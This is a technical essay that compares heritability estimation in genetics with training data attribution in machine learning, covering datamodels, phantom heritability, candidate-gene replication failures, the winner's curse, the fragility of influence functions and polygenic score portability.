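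In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, Gusev argues that the twin studies were wrong. Three methods, each applied to 14 or more traits, gave an average heritability of about 30%. One controls for the parents' DNA, one compares siblings who share more or less of their DNA, and the third is the sequencing study. Comparisons of relatives in general gave about 41%, and twin studies of the same traits gave 50–60%. Gusev attributes the higher figures to environments that relatives share. The agreement on 30% is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies covered mostly different traits and the twin figures came from other samples.

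The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, sets out the reply from people who trust twin studies. UK Biobank measured intelligence with a short test whose reliability is only about 0.61, so much of the variation in scores is measurement error. Correcting for this raises the estimated heritability from 33% to about 55%, which is within the range of twin estimates. The correction is reasonable, but it can't explain why the sequencing study's own estimates from relatives were, on average, only about 60% as high as typical twin estimates, a shortfall that extends to traits such as white blood cell count. The usual criticisms of twin studies don't easily explain the shortfall in such traits either, since few people choose a partner by blood count. Alexander concludes that neither side has won.

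The evidence against the twin estimates is strongest for education. Gusev notes that the sequencing study's estimates for education and intelligence fell from 48–61% to 32–34% after corrections for ancestry and geography, while the estimate for height barely changed. A separate comparison of about 80,000 pairs of siblings estimated the heritability of education at 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. That estimate is imprecise, but it makes a value as high as 40% very unlikely. For height, estimates from twins and from other relatives nearly agree. There is still too little evidence to judge the twin estimates for intelligence.

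Visscher (2026), in *In Defence of Behavioral Genetics*, objects to treating human behaviour as an exception to rules that geneticists accept for every other trait. He says heritability is useful because it sets an upper limit on how well DNA can predict a trait. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, argues against searching for one correct number, because heritability belongs to a trait in a particular population. He adds that even a firm number would leave us with almost no idea how genetic differences produce differences in behaviour. The two views are compatible, since the upper limit can differ between populations.

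### A heritability for models

Variance needs a population, and one trained model isn't a population. To define a counterpart of heritability, researchers have to say which other models they might have trained. The simplest choice is to include each document independently with probability p and to use a new random seed each time. The variance of a behaviour f across these models then has three parts:

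Var(f) = additive data effects + interactions + training randomness

The additive part is

Σⱼ θⱼ² p(1 − p)

where θⱼ is document *j*'s coefficient in the best linear datamodel. This closely matches the 2p(1 − p)β² that one variant explains, where the 2 reflects a person's two copies.

In the earlier example, a reply needs at least two of three near-duplicate documents. At p = ½, the additive variance is 3 × 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.1875, which is 75% of the total variance of 0.25. Because the example has no training randomness, this linear share is also the counterpart of narrow-sense heritability.

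Once the population of models is fixed, the calculation has the same form as in genetics. But human populations already exist, whereas researchers design the population of models, and the percentage depends on their design. A document that every model trains on (p = 1) contributes nothing to the variance. If researchers vary only the fine-tuning data, the text from earlier training will explain 0% of the differences between models, even though none of them could write a sentence without it. Similarly, genes give people ten fingers, but the heritability of finger number is low because most differences come from accidents. The percentage therefore describes differences between models and doesn't measure how much of an ability came from the data.

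### Comparing models with overlapping data

Calculating the additive part from the coefficients means estimating all of them first, which required training 300,000 models in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Saunshi and colleagues' shortcut, like Yang and colleagues' method, measures the total without estimating each contribution.

They draw one training set at random and then build a second from it. For each document, they copy the first set's decision with probability ρ and otherwise draw again. At ρ = 0 the two sets are unrelated, although with p = ½ they still share half their documents by chance. At ρ = ½ they share three quarters, and at ρ = 1 they are identical. The researchers train a model on each set, multiply the two outputs, and average this product over many such pairs. The average, h(ρ), follows a simple curve:

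h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

B₀ is the square of the average output, B₁ is the additive variance, and each later Bₖ is the variance from interactions among k documents. The powers of ρ arise because an interaction among k documents makes two models alike only if all k decisions were copied, which has probability ρᵏ.

To estimate B₁, it is therefore enough to measure h at a few values of ρ and fit a curve. The variance from interactions is then h(1) − B₀ − B₁. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the number of models required depends on the precision wanted but not on the number of training examples, whereas fitting a datamodel directly can require about as many models as there are examples, or more. Their theory treats f as an average over training randomness, which in practice requires perhaps 10 to 50 training runs on each set. Alternatively, one can train the two models in each pair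 with independent seeds, so that their randomness cancels out of the average product. The variance of individual outputs then exceeds h(1) − B₀ by the variance due to training randomness.

Geneticists have an almost identical formula for how much relatives resemble each other. If two people share a fraction r of their DNA through recent ancestors, the covariance between their traits is

r × (additive variance) + r² × (variance from pairs) + r³ × (variance from triples) + …

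plus terms for shared environment and for dominance (which needs two copies of a gene, so it has no counterpart in training data). Models trained on the same documents with different seeds correspond to identical twins (r = 1), and models with ρ = ½ to ordinary siblings.

Haseman–Elston regression uses the other end of the curve, where people are nearly unrelated. It regresses trait similarity on genetic similarity (Muneeb and Ascher, 2026, *Benchmarking Heritability Estimation Strategies Across 86 Configurations*). At that end, r² and r³ are tiny, so the slope is almost purely additive. Saunshi and colleagues do much the same when they fit h at small values of ρ.

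Models are easier to study in this way than people. Tall people tend to marry tall people, which distorts estimates of heritability from Haseman–Elston regression. Wainschtein and colleagues used this method to estimate the heritability of height at 0.862, which fell to 0.702 after they corrected for the distortion. Models don't need this correction if their training documents are drawn at random, because the documents are then independent. Using independent seeds also avoids the effects of a shared environment.

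The weakness of this method is that its estimates can be imprecise. Across 844 analyses of about 730 people each, Muneeb and Ascher got heritabilities from −0.862 to 2.735, although a share of variance must lie between 0 and 1. The choice of method affected the results, but samples that small would give erratic estimates with any method. Estimates for models can be imprecise too. For the three documents, the correlation between two models at ρ = 0.1 is 0.075. With 1,000 pairs of models, the standard error of that correlation is about 0.03, so the estimated additive share would be 0.75 with a standard error of about 0.3.

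### Phantom heritability

Twin studies avoid this problem by comparing people who are very alike, but then interactions get in the way. The classic formula is

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for non-identical twins)

Identical and non-identical twins both share a home, so subtracting the non-identical twins' correlation from the identical twins' correlation should cancel the home's effect. Non-identical twins share half of the additive genetic effects, so doubling the difference recovers the full additive effects.

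For the three documents, the correlation between two models is 0.75ρ + 0.25ρ³, which is 1 for "identical twins" and 0.406 at ρ = ½. Doubling the difference gives an estimated additive share of 1.19, which is more than the total variance and well above the true share of 0.75. The estimate is too high because doubling the difference weights additive effects by 1, but interactions between pairs by 1.5 and interactions among triples by 1.75. In this example, that gives 0.75 + 1.75 × 0.25 = 1.19.

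Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012), in *The mystery of missing heritability*, called this excess phantom heritability. It can arise when a trait depends on whichever of several biological inputs is lowest. In their example with four inputs, the trait's correlation is 62.4% between identical twins and 35.4% between non-identical twins. The formula gives a heritability of 54.0%, but the true additive figure is 25.4%. Geneticists who had found every variant would therefore believe they had found less than half of them.

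The size of the phantom heritability depends on a model of the disease that is hard to check. In 2012 geneticists knew of 71 locations linked to Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. Zuk and colleagues calculated that these explained 21.5% of the heritability if effects add up, but 57.5% if the disease depends on three pathways in this way. Only the largest studies have a realistic chance of finding the interactions directly. In a similar example, finding two variants that each raise the risk 1.3-fold takes about 4,900 people, while detecting the interaction between them takes about 450,000. Zuk and colleagues instead estimated heritability from the slope among nearly unrelated people. In simulations of the four-input trait with 1,000 people, this gave 25.8%, very close to the true value, but with a standard error of 8.2 points.

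Later evidence suggests that interactions usually don't explain most of the missing heritability, and Zuk and colleagues never claimed that they did. Additive effects measured by sequencing account for most of the heritability estimated from relatives. Gusev adds that the sibling method, which counts some interactions, and the method that controls for parents' DNA, which mostly doesn't, both gave average heritability estimates of about 30%. Body mass index may be an exception, with estimates of 39–55% from siblings and lower figures from the methods that exclude interactions. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* reports signs of interactions between pairs of variants in all 25 UK Biobank traits it covers, but interactions can be present in every trait and still account for only a little of the variance.

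There is less reason to dismiss interactions in models than in human genetics. Human variants are often rare, which makes interactions look additive, but researchers usually include each document about half the time. They can check for a phantom by comparing the slope at low overlap with the doubled difference, and if the doubled difference is much larger, interactions matter.

### How much do current methods explain?

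Ilyas and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between their datamodels' predictions and the actual outputs of models trained on new random subsets. Those outputs are averaged over repeated training, which removes most of the training randomness. Suppose the data account for 30% of the variance between individual models and randomness for 70%. A datamodel that predicted the averages perfectly would then have a correlation of only √0.3, or about 0.55, with the outputs of single runs. The 0.99 is good evidence that the images' effects on the margin are nearly additive, at least for random subsets of the kind they used, but it doesn't measure how far the data determine what one particular model does.

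Saunshi and colleagues applied their estimator to 1,000 test images and found that the "normalized residual" was below 0.1 for almost half of them. The residual is the variance from interactions divided by the average *squared* output, which includes B₀, so a value below 0.1 doesn't mean that the datamodel explains over 90% of the variance. For the three documents, the residual is 0.0625/0.5 = 0.125, although interactions make up 25% of the variance. For a photograph with an average margin of 5 and a variance of 1, half of it from interactions, the residual would be 0.5/26, or about 0.02. The estimator can also give the share of variance from interactions if B₀ is left out of the denominator. Saunshi and colleagues also found that linear datamodels fit worse for images near the decision boundary. The denominator may be partly responsible, because the average margin there is close to zero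 and B₀ adds almost nothing.

For gradient methods, the usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the comparison of summed attribution scores with retraining on random subsets. *FrED* (2026) gives the formula for a single query:

LDS = rank correlation between f(Sᵢ) and Σ τ(z), summed over z in Sᵢ

where f(Sᵢ) is the actual output of the model trained on subset Sᵢ, and τ(z) is the attribution score of example z. A score of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 that it does no better than guessing. Only the order counts, so a method can get a perfect LDS while predicting effects ten times too large.

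The square of the LDS roughly estimates the share of variance explained. For an image classifier, MAGIC's rank correlation of 0.96 corresponds to about 92%, compared with about 6% for the 0.25 of earlier methods. However, the test held the seed and data order fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that attribution for one specific model involves no randomness, so the removed examples caused all the differences that the method had to explain.

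When the seed does vary, randomness puts a ceiling on the LDS. If randomness accounts for half the variance in the outputs, even perfect scores will correlate with them at only about √0.5, or 0.71. Averaging five training runs per subset raises the ceiling to 0.91. An LDS of 0.3 could therefore come from a poor method or from a behaviour that depends mostly on the seed. Training twice on each subset is enough to tell which, because the correlation between the two runs shows how much of the variance the data could explain. This correlation plays the same role as heritability for polygenic scores.

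For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient of a single training example takes up 16 GB. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) shrink the gradients by keeping only the most informative directions and storing one bit for each. On GPT-2, this predicted the results of retraining better than other compression methods that used 16 times the storage. For models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, they instead measured how well the compressed scores reproduced ordinary influence scores. That shows how little the compression loses, but the compressed scores keep any error in the influence function.

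*LoRIF* (2026) also treats the LDS as impractical for the largest models and recommends the "tail-patch" score, which requires no retraining. Researchers train the finished model a little more on the top-ranked examples for a query and measure how much more likely the expected answer becomes. Across most of the methods compared, a higher LDS went with a higher tail-patch score, so the tail-patch score is useful for choosing between methods. But it tests only the top-ranked examples, so it can't show what share of a behaviour all the attribution scores together explain.

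### Where the rest goes

With enough small models to retrain, researchers could break a shortfall down step by step. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Measurement | Share of variance | Reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| All differences between models | 100% | |
| Correlation between models with the same data and different seeds | 60% | Training randomness |
| Additive effects, from the slope at low overlap | 50% | Interactions |
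| A datamodel's predictions for new models | 35% | Effects too weak to estimate |
| Influence scores for all the documents | 10% | Approximation error |
| Influence scores for a random tenth of the documents | 1% | Unscanned data |

A datamodel can miss many weak effects, which is the counterpart of hiding heritability. Suppose 10,000 documents each have a coefficient of 0.01 and one document has a coefficient of 0.2. With p = ½, the weak documents together contribute 0.25 to the variance and the strong one contributes 0.01. Saunshi and colleagues show that the LASSO penalty shrinks every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.02, the datamodel keeps only the strong document and loses over 96% of the additive variance. Early height studies missed most of the additive genetic variance in a similar way, because few variants could pass the significance threshold. The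 0.99 correlation suggests that no loss this large occurred on CIFAR-10, but with far fewer models the penalty would have to be stronger.

Unscanned data resemble the rare variants that DNA chips didn't measure, and both call for a wider search. Approximation error has no close counterpart in GWAS, which estimates effects from data on real people rather than deriving them from a formula. Reducing this error requires a better formula, and scanning more documents won't help. If training randomness limits the predictions, even a complete list of documents won't explain the differences that remain.

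## Would the same examples rank highest if the model were trained again?

If training randomness explains much of the variation between models, some documents may top an attribution ranking by luck. Lucky results misled geneticists in their early studies of "candidate" genes, which used small groups of people. They published thousands of these studies on depression and related traits, but a large study did not replicate the best-known findings.

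### The depression genes

The most popular candidate was 5-HTTLPR, a repeated stretch of DNA in the gene for a protein that transports serotonin. Early studies linked it to depression, but replications were inconsistent. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version, and their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. Other researchers looked for different variants in the same genes. Either approach could have been right, but each gave researchers more chances of a fluke. At the 0.05 threshold, 20 independent tests of variants with no effect give at least one significant result 64% of the time. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a systematic review, describes the typical interaction study as reporting large effects from a modest sample, with much freedom in how to analyse the data.

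The samples in candidate gene studies were far too small. Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, note that the strongest variant in a recent genome-wide scan for depression had an odds ratio of only 1.044. A study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that variant at the 0.05 threshold, but the median sample in a review of 103 gene-environment studies was 345. A study of that size would detect the variant about 6% of the time, and a variant with no effect would pass the same threshold 5% of the time.

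Selective publication hid the problem. In the same review, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The replications that found nothing also had larger samples than those that found an effect, the opposite of what we would expect if the effects were real. Pooling the published studies didn't help much. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists 26 genes that had been meta-analyzed by 2013. Seven were significant at 0.05, when chance would produce one or two, but a meta-analysis overestimates an effect if the studies that found nothing stay unpublished.

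Border and colleagues chose the 18 genes most studied in connection with depression and preregistered their analysis plan. They had data on 621,214 people, with 62,138 to 443,264 in each subsample. To avoid missing an effect, they used several definitions of depression and tested for interactions with childhood abuse, adult trauma and poverty. Their significance threshold for the 16 most studied variants was 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which is lenient because it doesn't correct for the number of outcomes and models they tested. DNA chips don't measure repeats like 5-HTTLPR, so the researchers inferred these from nearby variants, with an estimated accuracy of about 92% or better.

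Border and colleagues found no clear evidence that any of the variants affected depression, alone or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. The 18 included three of the seven genes that had passed in meta-analyses (*DRD4*, *SLC6A3* and *SLC6A4*). Border and colleagues also showed that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain the result.

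Replication improved when geneticists scanned the whole genome with a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, pooled their samples in large consortia and checked the hits in new people. The threshold and the larger samples are both needed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 variants have an odds ratio of 1.044 and the rest have no effect. Studies of 345 people with a threshold of 0.05 would find about 6 of the real ones and 495 false ones. With the strict threshold, studies of that size would find practically nothing, while studies of about 172,000 people would find 80 of the real ones and almost certainly no false ones. Checking the hits in an independent sample can also expose errors peculiar to the first study. The faulty chip in the longevity study, for instance, could have produced false associations that passed any threshold.

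### Five million scores

Attribution researchers make far more comparisons than candidate-gene researchers did. Like Ruis and colleagues before them, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million pieces of text. Suppose that none of these affects the query on average over training runs, and that the scores are normally distributed noise specific to one run. The top 500 are the highest 0.01%, so all of them would be more than 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest would typically be a little over 5. If only one piece of text had been scored, a score of 5 standard deviations would have a p-value of about 3 in 10 million.

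The Bonferroni correction, which geneticists used to set their threshold, divides 0.05 by the number of tests:

0.05 / 5,000,000 = 10⁻⁸ for one query

0.05 / (80 × 5,000,000) ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ for 80 queries

These thresholds correspond to about 5.6 and 6.3 standard deviations. Near-copies of the same document tend to get similar scores, as neighbouring genetic variants do, so there are somewhat fewer independent tests and the thresholds are a little too strict.

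Estimating the standard deviation of the noise is harder. A single model gives one score per document, and the spread of scores across documents mixes noise with real differences, so researchers have to retrain the model to separate the two. The noise also may not follow a bell curve. Grosse and colleagues found that the highest scores followed a power law, and if the noise has a similar tail, even a threshold of 6.3 standard deviations could be too low.

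### The winner's curse

The largest estimates are also too large on average, because an estimate is more likely to rank highest if its error is positive. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. In a study of 345 people, the variant with an odds ratio of 1.044 could reach significance only if its estimated effect were about seven times too large, an odds ratio of roughly 1.35. About a fifth of the significant results would point in the wrong direction.

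Suppose that a document's score in a training run is its average effect t plus noise e from that run:

s₁ = t + e₁ in the first run

s₂ = t + e₂ in the second run

If t and the noise are normally distributed around zero, the expected value of t for a document with first score s₁ is

R × s₁, where R = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

R is also the correlation between the scores from the two runs. If R is 0.3 and the top 500 documents average a score of 10 in the first run, their real average effect is about 3.

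A second training run corrects the overestimate without the formula. Researchers retrain the model with a new seed, score the same 500 documents again and use only the new scores. These should average about 3, because the luck that raised the documents' first scores doesn't affect the second run. Selecting a new top 500 from the second run would reintroduce the overestimate, but comparing that list with the first is still informative. If the scores were pure noise, the two lists would share only 0.05 documents on average.

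One extra run is enough to estimate the average effect of 500 documents, but the score of any single document remains noisy. Retraining also does not correct errors that recur in every run. For example, scaling all gradients to the same length favours short sentence fragments, and would probably favour many of the same fragments each time. Similarly, adding more participants of the same kind would not have removed the errors in the GIANT height data.

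### Are influence functions fragile?

The retraining experiments that researchers use to check attribution are noisy too, which complicated a dispute about influence functions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared predicted effects with the results of removing single examples and training further. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 for a tiny network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

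Correlations were mostly lower for larger networks on handwritten digits too. For the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. In one small network, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues measured the true effect of an image by removing it and training the finished model for two more passes through the data. But when they trained for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million is unlikely to be distinguishable from changes of that size.

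Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They suggest that Basu and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they didn't use statistical tests. The criticism is fair, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that width and depth have no effect. On larger image datasets, Epifano and colleagues saw the same sharp decline in accuracy that Basu and colleagues did.

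Epifano and colleagues blame that decline partly on the way researchers test influence functions. When they removed a digit and continued training, the test loss jumped around instead of settling, which suggests that the model had left the minimum that the influence formula describes. They also question the use of rank correlation. It was about 0.85 in two of their examples, but the predicted effects matched the actual ones (apart from scale) in only one. They conclude that there is no evidence that influence functions give inaccurate explanations, but if the tests are that flawed, they can't show that the explanations are accurate either.

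### Leaving out every image

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise in the true effects of leaving out a training image. They used two datasets small enough to leave out every training image in turn. One had 150 training images and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, or 135,000 pairs of a training image and a test image. The other had 500 training and 500 test photographs from CIFAR-10, or 250,000 pairs. They trained ten models on each full training set and ten on each version with an image missing, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. For each pair, they tested whether leaving out the training image changed the test image's loss on average.

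The table gives the average p-values for a small network and covers two attribution methods, influence functions and gradient cosine. Gradient cosine compares only the directions of two gradients.

| Images | What varied between runs | True leave-one-out effect | Influence function | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Initialisation | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Digits | Data order | 0.025 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
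| CIFAR-10 | Initialisation | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Data order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

Most digits had a consistent effect when only the data order varied, but when the initialisation varied, the noise was usually larger than the effect. Pairs of training and test examples with a reliable effect were rare, although Nguyen and colleagues found some in most of their experiments.

These averages are more useful for comparing conditions than for counting real effects. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of about 0.5, so the 0.692 suggests that this test was too cautious. But even in that case, such a test with a threshold of 0.05 would make about 6,750 of the 135,000 digit pairs look reliable by chance. Researchers would need new training runs to confirm any particular pair.

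More complex models gave noisier results. When only the data order varied, adding a third layer raised the average p-value for the digits from 0.025 to 0.370. The average was 0.786 for a vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network. This fits Basu and colleagues' finding that influence functions work less well in larger networks, but it suggests that part of the problem is that the effects themselves are unstable.

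The gradient cosine results show that a score can be stable without being good. With different initialisations, its average p-value for the digits was 0.003, although the true effects were much less consistent. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfidence. A score that counted the words in a document would be perfectly stable but wouldn't measure the document's influence.

Ten runs are also too few to detect small effects reliably. Suppose leaving out an image changes the average loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. Detecting this 80% of the time at the 0.05 threshold takes about 1,570 independent runs with the image and 1,570 without it. Datamodels are more efficient because researchers can use every run to estimate the effect of every image, just as geneticists use every person to test every variant. With 300,000 models trained on random halves of the data, the standard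 error of an image's effect is about 0.004 standard deviations of the output.

### Predicting a distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the variation between runs as part of what attribution should predict. Let P be the distribution of a model's output over many training runs that include example z, and Q the distribution over runs that leave it out. The distributional influence of z is then

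Δ(P, Q)

where Δ is a measure of how much the two distributions differ. It could be the difference between their means or their variances. Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

A difference in means can miss large changes in the distribution of predictions. Suppose models trained with z always give the correct answer a probability of 0.5, while half of those trained without it give 0 and the other half give 1. The average effect of z is zero, but without z the prediction depends entirely on the training run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression problem. Removing one data point moved the average prediction the most, but removing a different one had a larger effect on the whole distribution, because it made the predictions vary much more between runs.

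They also argue that influence functions suit this problem better than the usual derivation suggests. That derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point. A model with one parameter, θ, could instead have a loss with two equally deep valleys, at θ = −1 and θ = 1, with half of all training runs ending in each. If removing z increases θ at the bottom of each valley by 0.01, the influence function predicts −0.99 for a model at −1. A retrained model is equally likely to end up at 1.01, far from that prediction. But if we apply the predicted shift to many models, half move to −0.99 and half to 1.01, which is the same distribution that retraining would produce.

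Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove two general results, neither of which requires the loss to have a single valley. In the first, they calculate how a small change in an example's weight affects the model through every step of training. If training is long enough, its learning rate shrinks suitably and it ends in a local minimum, this effect approaches the influence function, except along directions where the loss is flat. In a test on a small regression dataset, the two calculations had a correlation of about 90% late in training. The second result assumes that trained models follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with lower loss are more probable. As the distribution concentrates on the lowest points, shifting each model by its influence function gives the best approximation to the distribution without z, provided the change is small.

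However, removing z might also change how often training ends in each valley. If the share of runs ending near 1 rose from 50% to 52%, the mean would rise by a further 0.04, four times the shift that the influence function predicts. The second theorem rules this out by assuming that the loss on z is the same at all the lowest points. Training for large language models also often stops well before it reaches a minimum, so the first theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

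The two-valley example helps explain the poor results of leave-one-out tests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". The correlation between their predictions and the results of retraining was close to zero for individual seeds, but very high when both were averaged over many seeds. Nguyen and colleagues had found no such correlation between averages. They had only ten runs per training set and tested influence functions and simpler gradient comparisons, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues calculated effects through the whole training run.

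Averaging also helped in a more practical test. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with ten different seeds and used influence functions to find 5,000 training images that seemed to lower its accuracy. They removed those images and retrained with the same seeds. Choosing the images separately for each seed improved accuracy, but choosing them by their average score over all ten seeds improved it more. This makes sense if much of each seed's ranking was noise.

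A seed's own scores may not work best even when researchers reuse that seed. Removing images changes which ones appear together in later batches, and small differences early in training can lead to a quite different solution. The tests of MAGIC avoided such large changes by using a fixed data order and smooth training.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to look beyond the average. Suppose that removing one suspect example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the others. The average gain is the same. Someone who plans to train only once may prefer the certain gain from removing the first example, but someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

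They define influence by how easily one could tell from the results of training whether an example, or a group of examples, was in the data. Two kinds of error are possible. Let α be the probability of concluding that the data were missing when they were there, and β the probability of the opposite mistake. Lowering one usually raises the other. Panda and colleagues prove that, for training made up of many similar steps, the trade-off approaches the one for two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart:

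μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and μ is the influence score. If we accept a 5% risk of the first error, we would notice that the data were missing 26% of the time when μ is 1, and 91% of the time when it is 3.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from checkpoints of one run. At each checkpoint, it compares the query's gradient with the gradient of a random batch that includes the example and with the gradient of a batch that doesn't. It also subtracts results from a second model, trained alongside the first, to make the measurements less dependent on each other. The score depends on how well the measurements with the example can be distinguished from those without it.

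Panda and colleagues tested f-INE by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on instructions that included 50 negatively slanted examples about Joe Biden. The top 20% of training examples in f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted ones, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. f-INE found mislabelled digits about as well as TracIn and better than influence functions or TRAK.

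f-INE's scores were also more stable than LESS's over three training runs. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean) was 64% lower when averaged over the whole dataset. Part of this difference may come from how f-INE calculates its score. The coefficient becomes huge when a mean is close to zero, which can easily happen when LESS averages positive and negative similarities. f-INE tries many cut-offs between the two sets of measurements and keeps the value of μ furthest from zero, which tends to exaggerate scores even for examples with no effect, as in a small winner's curse. The recovery of the slanted examples is better evidence for the method, since Panda and colleagues knew which ones they had planted.

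### The average, or one model's history

A developer choosing data for a future model needs each example's average effect over many runs, because the next run will differ at random from the last. General claims, such as that a certain kind of document makes models more polite, also require the average. Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only where the effect is large compared with the noise, which is sensible for both purposes. A developer who can train only once may also care how much the effect varies, and might leave out an example that makes the results erratic even if its average effect is good.

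Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a dangerous reply needs to study the training run that produced that particular model. Suppose the behaviour appears with only one seed in ten, and in those runs it depends entirely on one document. The document's average effect is then a tenth of its effect in the deployed model, and nine out of ten retrainings with new seeds would suggest that it was harmless. To test its role, the investigators should repeat the original run with the same initialisation and data order, but give the document a weight of zero. MAGIC is designed to predict the result of such an experiment. Its scores contain no noise from the choice of seed, so significance thresholds based on variation between seeds don't apply. Approximation errors can still put the wrong documents at the top.

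Repeating a run exactly requires the original code, seed and data order, which outside researchers rarely have for a commercial model. They can still measure how the finished model responds to further training on a document. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, scores from gradient methods agreed much better with the effect of taking one extra training step on an image than with the effect of training without that image from the start.

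## Do attributions hold across methods and models?

A document can keep its rank through every retraining but lose it when researchers switch to another attribution method or a larger model. They often have to switch because the most accurate methods require too much compute to run on the largest models. Similarly, polygenic scores lose accuracy in people unlike those in the original study, as the height score did in people of mostly African ancestry.

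### Why polygenic scores lose accuracy

Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities*, used European data to build polygenic scores for 17 body measurements and blood traits, then tested them on other people in UK Biobank. Compared with Europeans, accuracy was 1.6 times lower in Hispanic or Latino Americans, 1.7 times lower in South Asians, 2.5 times lower in East Asians and 4.9 times lower in Africans. When they ran genome-wide association studies of equal size in Britain and Japan, people in each country got more accurate predictions from their own country's study, so the gap is not only because Europeans are easier to predict.

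Part of the loss comes from differences in variant frequency between populations. A variant with a frequency of 40% in Europe and 5% elsewhere explains about five times as much variance in Europe, even if each copy has the same effect. Scans also detect common variants more easily, so a European score may leave out variants that are common only in other populations.

Linkage disequilibrium also differs between populations, which matters because many variants in a score are only correlated with a nearby causal variant. If that correlation is 0.9 in the study population and 0.4 in another, the variant in the score captures 81% of the causal variant's contribution in the first and 16% in the second. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, estimate that differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies together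 explain 70–80% of the accuracy lost in people of African ancestry for traits such as body mass index. Differences in environment may account for some of the rest, because they can change a variant's effect or add variation that no genetic score can predict.

Polygenic scores lose accuracy gradually as genetic distance from the study sample grows. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) used 20 principal components to measure each person's genetic distance from the centre of the sample. Across 84 traits, the correlation between this distance and the score's accuracy averaged −0.95. Even among people of European ancestry in Los Angeles, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. However, they calculated accuracy from a model that assumes every variant has the same effect in everyone, so their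 figures can't reflect differences in effects between people.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined individual prediction errors in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*. For height, genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in people's squared errors. This small figure is not very surprising, because one person's error is mostly luck. If a score explained 40% of the variance in half the sample and 10% in the other half, knowing which half a person belonged to would still explain only about 2% of the variation in squared errors. Their comparison with neighbourhood deprivation is harder to dismiss. For most of the 15 traits, a measure of deprivation explained more of the variation in squared errors than genetic distance did.

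Accuracy can also vary a lot among people of similar ancestry. In *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020) studied only UK Biobank's "White British" participants. Their scores explained 1.15 times as much of the variance in diastolic blood pressure in women as in men, and 1.4 times as much of the variance in body mass index in the youngest quarter as in the oldest. For years of schooling, the scores explained twice as much in the poorest quarter as in the richest, which is about as large as the average gap in accuracy between Europeans and East Asians. Linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies barely differ between these groups. The same variants seemed to matter in each group, but their estimated effects were larger where prediction was better. The researchers chose these three traits because they had reason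 to expect differences, so the gaps may not be typical.

### Twelve rankings of the same documents

In attribution, repeatability means that one method gives similar scores after the model is retrained, while agreement means that different methods give similar scores for the same model. Neither guarantees the other. A keyword search always gives the same ranking but may disagree with every gradient method. Two gradient methods may agree about one model, but both may rank the examples differently than before once the model is retrained.

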